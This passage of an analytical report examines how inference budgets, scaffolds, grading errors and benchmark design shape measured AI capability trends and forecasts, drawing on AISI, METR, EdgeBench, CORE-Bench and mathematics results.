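and a published score is the value of this curve at one $n$. The method assumes that an agent works the same way whatever its budget. METR (2026), in a survey of capability metrics, notes that a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's, so agents should ideally know their budget in advance.

On difficult agent tasks, $S(n)$ often rises by about the same number of points each time the budget doubles. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain this in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* by looking at individual tasks. Successful runs on any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the curve for that task rises steeply over a narrow range of budgets. Because that range differs from task to task, the average across tasks rises gradually.

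Longer tasks generally need more tokens. *More compute, more capability* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) plots the fewest tokens any agent needed for each task against the time a skilled human would need, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of the institute's own cybersecurity tasks. It reports a power law, $T = c\,h^{a}$, where $T$ is tokens, $h$ is human time and $a$ is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If $a = 1$ and an hour-long task takes a million tokens, a cap of 2.5 million cuts off every task longer than two and a half hours, while shorter tasks still get a full attempt. Raising the cap to 50 million moves the cut-off to 50 hours.

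The power law is only a rough guide. AISI also writes that a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens and an hour-long task uses millions, which suggests that token use rises more steeply than an exponent of 1 would give. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds only a modest rank correlation (0.32) between human difficulty ratings and token use. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour.

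### What larger budgets added

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments in detail. AISI ran three Claude Opus models and three GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in one ReAct scaffold. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct and five without. The scaffold shortened old history when the context filled up, and the model could keep submitting answers. AISI added earlier results from ten models on 71 narrow cyber tasks, with up to 50 million tokens each, and from five models on a simulated 32-step network attack.

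The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level that published evaluations typically use. The last column divides that gain by the base-10 logarithm of the budget increase, because some budgets rose far more than others.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
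| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but with a budget increase of just 37%, and all six models were still improving at the cap. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit.

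These curves can't fall, because each run is scored on its best answer, even if the model later replaces it with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

On the narrow cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the budget. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only at 10 million tokens or more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that even with the 50-million-token cap, runs cost about \$10 on average and less than \$60 at most.

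### From a higher line to a steeper one

The best models had an 80% time horizon on the cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

A trend that is 60% steeper has 1.6 times as many doublings a year, so each doubling takes $1/1.6 = 62.5\%$ as long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, though for a slightly longer period. Based on that figure, the larger budget would shorten the doubling time to about 2.9 months, so the horizon would grow about 17-fold a year instead of 6-fold.

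The slope changes only because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. Let $G$ be the ratio of a model's horizon at 50 million tokens to its horizon at 2.5 million. If $G$ were the same for every model, the larger budget would raise the whole line without changing its slope, as would a scaffold that helped every model equally. The trend at the larger budget has about 1.53 more doublings a year, so $G$ must have grown by a factor of $2^{1.53} \approx 2.9$ in a year. If $G$ is 7 at the frontier now, it would have been about 2.4 a year earlier.

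For a forecast, both changes matter. Suppose someone extends each line to a working month of 167 hours.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4.7 months | 30 months |
| 14 hours | 4.7 months | 17 months |
| 14 hours | 2.9 months | about 10 months |

Most of the difference comes from the higher starting point, and the steeper slope takes off roughly another six months.

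McFadyen and colleagues compared models task by task to find out why newer ones do better. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its five attempts succeeded. Newer models could reach more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and on five of them they solved reachable tasks more consistently. They needed fewer tokens on only four. This pattern is consistent with a slope that rises with the budget, because the ability to do harder tasks helps only when the budget is large enough to finish them. Using fewer tokens on the same tasks helps most at small budgets, since at large ones the older model finishes too.

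The 60% figure is shaky. The longest task in AISI's cyber suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite. AISI had earlier kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens partly because recent models succeeded too often without the cap for AISI to calculate a horizon. The later estimate comes from a statistical fit that extrapolates beyond what the tasks can measure.

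There is stronger evidence that the budget has a large effect in cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, using its own 291 tasks, found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 to 10 million tokens. This effect may not extend to all software work, since METR found that raising Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's horizon.

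High-budget runs become expensive when an evaluator needs many tasks and repeats. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at a million tokens were enough to tell successive model generations apart. They found it much harder to predict which new tasks a model would solve, which a forecaster would often care about more.

### Hours of work: EdgeBench

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), released in July, measures the budget in hours. It has 134 tasks, from scientific data analysis to games, on which human experts spent an average of 57 hours. In each 12-hour run, an agent tests its work locally and submits versions to a separate judge, which returns scores or comments. ByteDance ran five models three times on each task, the GPT models in Codex and the others in Claude Code.

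The average of the best scores so far closely follows what ByteDance calls a log-sigmoid law:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

$S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and $\beta$ sets how abruptly the score rises. Claude Opus 4.8's published scores lie near a curve with a ceiling of 55, a $t_{\text{mid}}$ of 48 minutes and $\beta = 1$. These are rounded values chosen by hand for this report, not ByteDance's fit.

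| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Curve | 39.3 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 51.6 |

On this curve, a second 12 hours would add less than 2 points.

The formula is the Fisher–Pry substitution curve with the logarithm of time in place of time. ByteDance derives it by assuming that each solved part of a task helps with the unsolved parts. If $x$ is the share solved, the rate of progress is then proportional to $x(1-x)$. This rate is measured against log time because harder parts require exponentially more searching.

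To test the law, ByteDance fitted it separately to each of the six task families and to longer runs of 28 hours (80 tasks, four models) and 72 hours (18 tasks, two models). All the fits were close, with $R^2$ of at least 0.993 for the longer runs. ByteDance also fitted the law to the first 6.5 hours of each 12-hour curve and predicted the rest with a typical error below one point. This is a fairly easy test, because Opus 4.8 gained only about 3 points in the second half of its runs, so a forecast of no change would have been off by about 3 points at most.

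Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one. The data therefore support a curve that flattens on a log scale, but hardly distinguish this curve from the other three. Individual tasks often show long plateaus and sudden jumps rather than a smooth curve. The fitted ceiling may be especially unreliable, since a logistic curve once badly underestimated the ceiling for Moore's law.

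EdgeBench shows that one long run can score higher than several fresh attempts with the same total time. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 after 12 continuous hours, but 36.1 when ByteDance split the time into six two-hour attempts and kept the best.

These results give mixed support to the idea that better models benefit more from a bigger budget. Between hour 2 and hour 12, Opus 4.8's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro grew from 15.7 to 20.3 points. Relative to their hour-2 scores, though, four of the five models improved by 32% or 33%, and GLM-5.1 improved by 44%. Opus 4.8's lead would therefore widen with longer runs on a chart in points, but not on a log scale.

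ByteDance also reports that learning speed, defined as the gain in score over two hours, has doubled about every three months. To separate learning from prior knowledge, it used 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts all scored around 7 points. The two-hour gain rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on their best score, though newer models didn't always submit more often.

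Progress also looks very fast on this second, quite different set of tasks. But the trend comes from 18 tasks, top models from a period of less than a year, and a single two-hour budget. It can't continue for long on this scale, because scores started at 7 out of 100 and can rise by at most 93 points. The trend also describes systems rather than models alone, because the scaffolds differ and kept changing.

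### Equal tokens, equal money or equal share of human cost

A fair comparison over time has to hold something constant, such as the number of tokens, the dollar budget or the budget as a share of human cost. Suppose last year's model costs \$1 per million tokens and has a one-hour horizon with 10 million tokens, or \$10. A human expert costs \$100 an hour, so the model's budget is 10% of the human cost of a task at its horizon. This year's model costs \$5 per million tokens. Its horizon is 1.5 hours with 2 million tokens (\$10), 3 hours with 6 million (\$30) and 4 hours with 10 million (\$50).

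| Held constant | New model's tokens | New model's cost | New horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (10 million) | 10 million | \$50 | 4 hours | 6 months |
| Money (\$10) | 2 million | \$10 | 1.5 hours | about 20 months |
| Share of human cost (10%) | 6 million | \$30 | 3 hours | about 8 months |

The same two models give three different trends, and the order of those trends can change with token prices. If the new model were cheaper per token than the old one, \$10 would buy more than 10 million of its tokens, and the equal-money trend would be faster than the equal-token one.

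Giving each system the same number of tokens is the easiest rule to apply, and it helps researchers keep differences in run budget from affecting a comparison between models. But token prices differ between models, and the same model can use very different numbers of tokens in different scaffolds. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) argues that counting cheap cached text at full weight only moves a curve sideways on a log scale. That is fine for studying one system's curve, but the size of the shift may differ between systems, so two systems that use the same number of tokens can still cost different amounts to run.

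A spending cap set as a share of human cost grows with the length of the task, which removes much of the bias against long tasks. Current benchmarks often don't come close to using such a cap. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), a post by METR researchers, gives the example of WeirdML, where a person would take a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars per task, while agents spend a few dollars at most. It is difficult to choose which human to base the cap on, because people can take very different amounts of time on the same task. In one case, a contractor took 81 minutes on a fix that took a maintainer 5 minutes.

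To measure misuse risk, evaluators should fix the run budget in money, at an amount a plausible attacker could pay. An attacker may be unable to hire a skilled accomplice at any price, so an agent that costs more than an expert could still be dangerous. Since attackers' budgets vary, evaluators should report results at several amounts, including one high enough that the success rate stops rising with further spending, if it ever does. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. At AISI's costs per run, almost anyone could afford the larger budget.

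For economic adoption, it is better to hold the run budget at a constant share of human cost, because an employer can usually pay a person instead. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) calculates hourly costs from a METR chart of horizon against spending. For each hour a task would take a human, OpenAI's o3 cost about \$40 at its cheapest but \$350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, compared with \$120 per hour for a human engineer. Ord concludes that rising spending explains part of METR's trend and that practical use will increasingly lag behind it.

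His evidence is limited, as he partly acknowledges. The chart covered few models, and METR had estimated OpenAI's prices from those of the older o1. His method also divides the spending limit for every task by the horizon. Successes on tasks much longer than the horizon help raise it, and those successes probably cost the most, so the result can overstate the cost of a task at the horizon.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes a more basic objection. If a task twice as long takes twice as many tokens, spending per task rises with the horizon but remains the same share of human cost, so this kind of progress can continue without agents becoming too expensive to use. Redwood suspects that most of the gains of 2025 were of this kind, but its charts use invented data. Ord's worry would be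 justified if, at a constant share of human cost, horizons grew much more slowly than in METR's headline series.

The share should include everything the job requires. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent for the same money. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR tried this on NanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimates that human contributors need about \$2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero, for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to about \$3,000 for the best models, roughly what a person needs for a 1.2% improvement. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the agent's spending went on the computers that ran its experiments, so a cap on tokens would not have limited most of the spending.

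## Have task measures shown jumps in AI that model measures missed?

If a scaffold causes a jump, the best-system series should jump while the fixed-scaffold series stays on its trend, with both measured on the same tasks by the same grader. If both series jump, a better model is the likelier cause, and a measure of models would have shown the jump too.

Few benchmarks have the data for this test, because evaluators rarely run the same models in an old and a new scaffold. CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), comes closest. In each of its 45 tasks, the agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

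### One model upgrade in two scaffolds

HAL's standard scaffold for this benchmark was CORE-Agent. In December 2025 the HAL team announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that researcher Nicholas Carlini had scored much higher by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. HAL's pages *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* list the results for four models. For CORE-Agent, the table gives the higher score from two reasoning settings.

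| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

Opus 4.5 solved 4 fewer tasks than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but 16 more in Claude Code. The effect of upgrading the model therefore differed between the two scaffolds by 20 tasks out of 45, or 44 percentage points. Each score comes from a single run, so the loss of 4 tasks could easily be chance, but the gain of 16 almost certainly isn't.

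From August to November, the best score by any system rose from 51% to 78%, but anyone who tracked models only in CORE-Agent would have seen no progress. This is the pattern the test is meant to detect.

The jump is small, though, when measured in years of earlier progress. The best score was around 20% when the benchmark came out in 2024. If the rise from there to 51% took about a year, the next 27 points would have taken roughly ten months at the same rate. They took under four months, so the discontinuity is about half a year.

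Missing data also make the jump look more sudden than it was. Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in Claude Code, but nobody had reported that result when the model came out in September. If someone had, the record would have risen in two steps, of 11 and 16 points.

On HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, a correct answer cost about \$17.90 with Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, \$8.90 with Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, and \$2.50 with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. HAL ignores discounts for cached text, so the ratios between these costs are rough. Still, a chart of cost per solved task would have shown the new model's advantage even in CORE-Agent, the old scaffold, where its accuracy fell.

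### The grading corrections and the follow-up

The HAL team then raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95% by correcting the grading. The automatic grader had been too strict on eight tasks, for instance by rejecting answers over tiny decimal differences. The team removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online. The corrections don't explain the rise from 42% to 78%, because both scores came from the old grader. But the rise from 42% to 95% reflects changes in both the scaffold and the grading.

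In June 2026, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues went through the agents' logs and found more problems (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*). Fifteen of the original tasks contained errors, and in 20 an agent could get the answer from existing files without reproducing anything. They removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10, which left 39. They then ran three recent models on the corrected benchmark.

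| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex) |

Opus 4.5's score in CORE-Agent rose from 42% to 82% without a switch to another model or scaffold. Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent shrank from 36 points to 8, with a 95% interval of very roughly −8 to 23. Some of this shrinkage is a ceiling effect, but the lead also fell by more than half in log-odds, from 1.57 to 0.65.

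Corrected grading explains only part of CORE-Agent's rise. Even if the old grader had wrongly failed CORE-Agent on all eight tasks that the HAL team regraded, correcting those grades would have raised its score only to 27 out of 44, or 61%. The rest must come from the replaced and repaired tasks, the looser grading rules, the run limits, changes to the scaffold or luck. In the follow-up, CORE-Agent could spend five hours on a task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. Nadgir and colleagues did not test these changes one at a time.

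The old grader may even have understated Claude Code's advantage. One fault was that it rejected an unrounded number from a text file when the expected answer was the rounded number in a figure. In the follow-up, Opus 4.5 read its answer from an image in 62% of CORE-Agent runs and 3% of Claude Code runs. If Opus 4.5 worked the same way in December, this fault would have lowered Claude Code's score more than CORE-Agent's.

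So Opus 4.5 probably could reproduce 80% to 90% of these results when it came out, and the score of 42% was far too low. It is much less clear that Claude Code was necessary, since CORE-Agent later came close. We also don't know whether scores with the fixed scaffold were really flat. Nadgir and colleagues didn't run Opus 4.1 on the corrected tasks. If it scored low on them with CORE-Agent, that would mean a better test could have shown the gain from the model upgrade without a change of scaffold.

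The HAL team offered two explanations for the original gap. The Claude 4.5 models might be tuned to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might hold back stronger models. The second explanation looks doubtful now that Opus 4.6 has solved every task using CORE-Agent.

Large scaffold effects remained after the grading errors were corrected. GPT-5.4 scored 44 points higher in Codex than in CORE-Agent. Upgrading from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added 18 points in CORE-Agent but only 3 in Claude Code and none in OpenCode.

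Two scaffolds can also get equal scores while failing different tasks. Opus 4.5 failed 7 of 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 7 in OpenCode, but only one task failed in both, so the results differed on 12 tasks (31%). Part of this difference is probably luck, and the model used extended thinking only in OpenCode. The causes of failure differed too. Across all three models, 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures came from computing or reporting the wrong quantity, while 14 of OpenCode's 20 came from software that wouldn't install or from repeated failed repairs that used up the time.

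Some of CORE-Agent's failures were ordinary bugs. In one GPT-5.4 run, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. The model searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. The score from such a run is a poor measure of both the model and the scaffold's design.

### Open problems in mathematics

The largest jump on any AI task so far is probably in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the help of internal Claude models.

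At the earlier average of less than one problem a year, 32 problems would have taken at least 34 years, so the discontinuity is at least 33 years. Even at the record rate of four a year, it would be more than seven years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no comparable jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The index rose 20 points in a year, compared with a trend of 14, which puts it about five months ahead of trend.

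These two results are compatible. Suppose a model's chance of solving an open problem follows the index's own formula, with the slope that Epoch estimated for ARC-AGI (about 0.2) and an invented difficulty of 180. If the index rose steadily from 154 to 174, the expected number of solved problems would have changed like this:

| | Index | Chance per problem | Expected solutions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
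| November 2025 | 154 | 0.6% | about 1 |
| May 2026 | 164 | 3.9% | about 4 |
| November 2026 | 174 | 23% | about 23 |

The number of solutions rose from 3 in the previous six months to 19 in the last six, with no break in the index. A count of solved problems stays near zero until models reach the level the problems require, just as early aircraft were absent from the Atlantic records until they could cross the ocean.

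The index can also lag behind the models that solve math problems, because it mostly covers models that outsiders can test. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) dates the first historically significant AI proof to May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture about distances between points. Ten more advances followed in August from Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released.

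### Models, agent teams, checkers or effort?

None of this shows that scaffolds caused the jump in mathematics. The best evidence on the cause comes from the 372 results that OpenAI published in October. OpenAI stated that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and \$100 to \$1,000. That rules out large teams of agents for most of these results.

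One exception is a result, among the strongest, that excludes zeros of the Riemann zeta function from a quarter of the region where they might have been. It did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computation.

The role of proof checkers is harder to determine. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results, but a system can write a Lean proof either as part of its search or afterwards. Feedback from Lean made a very large difference on AutoformBench, but that benchmark requires proofs in Lean, while most of OpenAI's results are ordinary papers. OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard to tell how the model worked on the rest.

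The scale of the effort probably contributed a good deal to the count. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and got results on 372 (9%). Of these, 63% were full solutions and 27% covered special cases. No group of mathematicians has ever seriously attempted 4,000 open problems within a few months. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost about eleven times as much as a single attempt, or roughly \$1,000 to \$11,000.

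The jump seems to come mainly from a stronger model applied to a great many problems. To test this, someone could give a 2025 model the same problems, prompt and budget. If it solved almost none, the jump would be due to the model, and the count would have captured an improvement in models that the index smoothed over.

### A break in a measure of models

Pretraining loss, the purest model-level metric, also began falling faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

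Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. By November, loss was about four and a half years ahead of its old trend, compared with five months for the Epoch index. The loss trend also changed before most of the mathematical results. So in 2026, at least, a measure that involves no scaffold or tools departed from its trend more clearly than an index built from benchmark scores. This is some evidence against the idea that measures of models miss progress.

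The break may be specific to OpenAI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep section of the line reflects OpenAI catching up, and it needn't continue. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published his company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

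Epoch AI finds that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds an acceleration in METR's time horizon and in an index of mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI's loss stayed on its slow trend throughout that period. In 2026, the loss showed a break that the task measures missed.

In the second mismatch, loss shows a break that appears in neither Epoch's index nor METR's own index, MCI, which METR used in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In a tentative research note, METR suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If a model predicts text much better than its predecessors but gains less from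 long reasoning, its loss can drop sharply while its benchmark scores stay near their trend.

A series that takes the best result from any company can also misrepresent when each one sped up. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist splits the Epoch index by company and finds that OpenAI's growth roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The 2024 break in the overall frontier was largely due to OpenAI overtaking the other companies. Anthropic's break may be the same speed-up from reasoning models, arriving a year later, rather than a new acceleration. The data for each company are sparse, so these results are tentative.

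### False jumps

Several things can make a task score jump when no system has improved by nearly as much.

Grading errors affect strong systems more than weak ones. If a grader wrongly fails 18% of correct answers, a system that really solves 20% of the tasks scores 16%, and one that solves 95% scores 78%. Correcting the grader adds 4 points to the first score and 17 to the second. If an evaluator regrades only the newest system, as happened with CORE-Bench Hard, the latest gain looks even larger.

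All-or-nothing scoring can turn a steady gain into a sudden one. Suppose a task has five questions and counts as solved only if every answer is right. If accuracy on each question rises from 60% to 90%, the share of tasks solved rises from 8% to 59%. Counts of solved open problems are also all-or-nothing, because they leave out proofs of special cases. A count that required full solutions would exclude nearly 140 of OpenAI's 372 results.

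Changes in the test setup can raise or lower scores. Epoch's upgrade of its setup raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, but even a routine software update can lower them. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on the corrected CORE-Bench was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex than in version 0.130.0. In the later version, the model ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as many tokens. A series of scores that switched to the later version between two models would have shown a drop that neither model caused.

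Saturated benchmarks cause a different error. On the corrected CORE-Bench, the best system solved all 39 tasks and the next four each missed one, so the top score can no longer rise. If evaluators move to a harder benchmark, scores start low and can rise quickly, which looks like a burst of progress after a pause. Costs can keep changing while accuracy is flat. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 97.4%, the same as GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, but cost about 60% less.

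Even a clean measurement can mislead if the scale is uneven, as Nguyen and Fithian found for short tasks on METR's time horizon.

### A benchmark score and the job itself

The series in this comparison mostly record benchmark scores, which are a proxy for the work people want done. In March 2026, METR tested how good a proxy one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is. Four maintainers of three projects covered by the benchmark reviewed 296 code changes from five AI models, including 265 that had passed its tests, and decided whether they would accept each change into the project. They didn't know whether a change came from a model or a person.

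The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the models' changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, breaking other code in the project, and failing to fix the bug.

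The gap between benchmark scores and acceptance by maintainers is well established, but it is less clear whether the gap is growing. METR estimates that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the standard error is 5.5. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects it has the opposite sign.

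In METR's data, many more changes passed the automatic tests with Claude Opus 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of them, mostly because of code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next Anthropic model in the sample, improved mainly in quality. The benchmark therefore makes the upgrade to Opus 4 look more important, even though the upgrade to Sonnet 4.5 mattered more to the maintainers.

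METR took the models' code changes from Epoch AI's benchmark runs, which all used the same scaffold. The models had no chance to revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompts and elicitation could fix many of the quality problems. If so, a scaffold that checks a project's style rules could produce a jump in accepted changes while the benchmark score hardly moved.

Reproducing research shows a similar gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work. Nadgir and colleagues had five co-authors reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex, a system that solves about 95% of the corrected CORE-Bench. Working alone took 2.1 times as long as working with the agent. That figure is probably too low, because 5 of the 25 solo sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the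 agent did the whole reproduction once a person had started it.

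## How should forecasts count gains from scaffolds and tools?

One group of forecasters has already tried to count scaffold gains separately, and its predictions have come due. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted that by January 2026 the best agents in a plain scaffold would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified. For agents in the best scaffolds available, they predicted 87%. (Their introduction gives 55% and 85%.)

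### A forecast with two levels of elicitation

The method goes from release date to benchmark score in two steps. Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models, gives each model an Elo rating like a chess player's. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings of the leading models over time, then a logistic curve from rating to benchmark score:

$$E = a + b\,t, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(c + d\,E),$$

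where $t$ is the release date and $E$ the rating. Substituting the line into the curve gives another logistic curve in $t$, so the detour through Elo doesn't change the shape of the forecast. Its advantage is that the line can use ratings of leading models that nobody has run on the agent benchmark.

To choose a method, they backtested six candidates on 38 models. They split the models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and used it to predict the next. They then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The table gives the typical error for leading models, in percentage points.

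| Intermediate measure | Starting from release date | Starting from training computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| First principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The first principal component is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. It did slightly better than Elo, but many leading models lacked the scores needed to calculate it.

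The backtest's error of 9.5 points doesn't measure how well the method predicts the effect of scaffolds, because the backtest used six benchmarks of questions and instructions, such as GPQA, and none that needs an agent. It tested only the link between release date and model ability. Some of its test periods were also as short as two months, while the forecast was made eleven months ahead.

For their agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with two command shells and a file editor, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in this scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use that model. The low-elicitation forecast uses only runs in the simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast adds scores from public leaderboards.

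On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the two forecasts for January 2026 were much closer, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because few people had worked on scaffolds for it. If so, the gap between the forecasts depends partly on how much work has gone into scaffolds, and a small gap may mean only that few people have looked for a better one.

### How the predictions turned out

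The closest match to the simple scaffold is mini-SWE-agent, which the developers of SWE-bench use to compare models. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the February 2026 results that Willison lists, with 76.8%. It also had the best reported score in any scaffold, 80.9%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*.

| | Forecast for January 2026 | Result | Forecast date for 90% | When a system passed 90% |
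|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation | 54% | 76.8% | January 2028 | by September 2026 |
| High elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | March 2026 | April 2026 |

The low-elicitation forecast was 23 points too low, and its date for reaching 90% was at least 16 months too late. By September 2026, ten models had scored above 90% using mini-SWE-agent on Vals AI's leaderboard.

The scaffold may explain part of the forecast's error. Mini-SWE-agent has fewer tools than the scaffold in the forecast, but it allows 250 steps by default. If it had raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 33% to 49%, the lowest score Guo and colleagues list for that model in later scaffolds, it would have multiplied the odds of success by about 1.95. Dividing the odds for Opus 4.5 by the same factor lowers its score from 76.8% to 63%, which is still 9 points above the forecast. Most of the remaining error presumably comes from the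 models.

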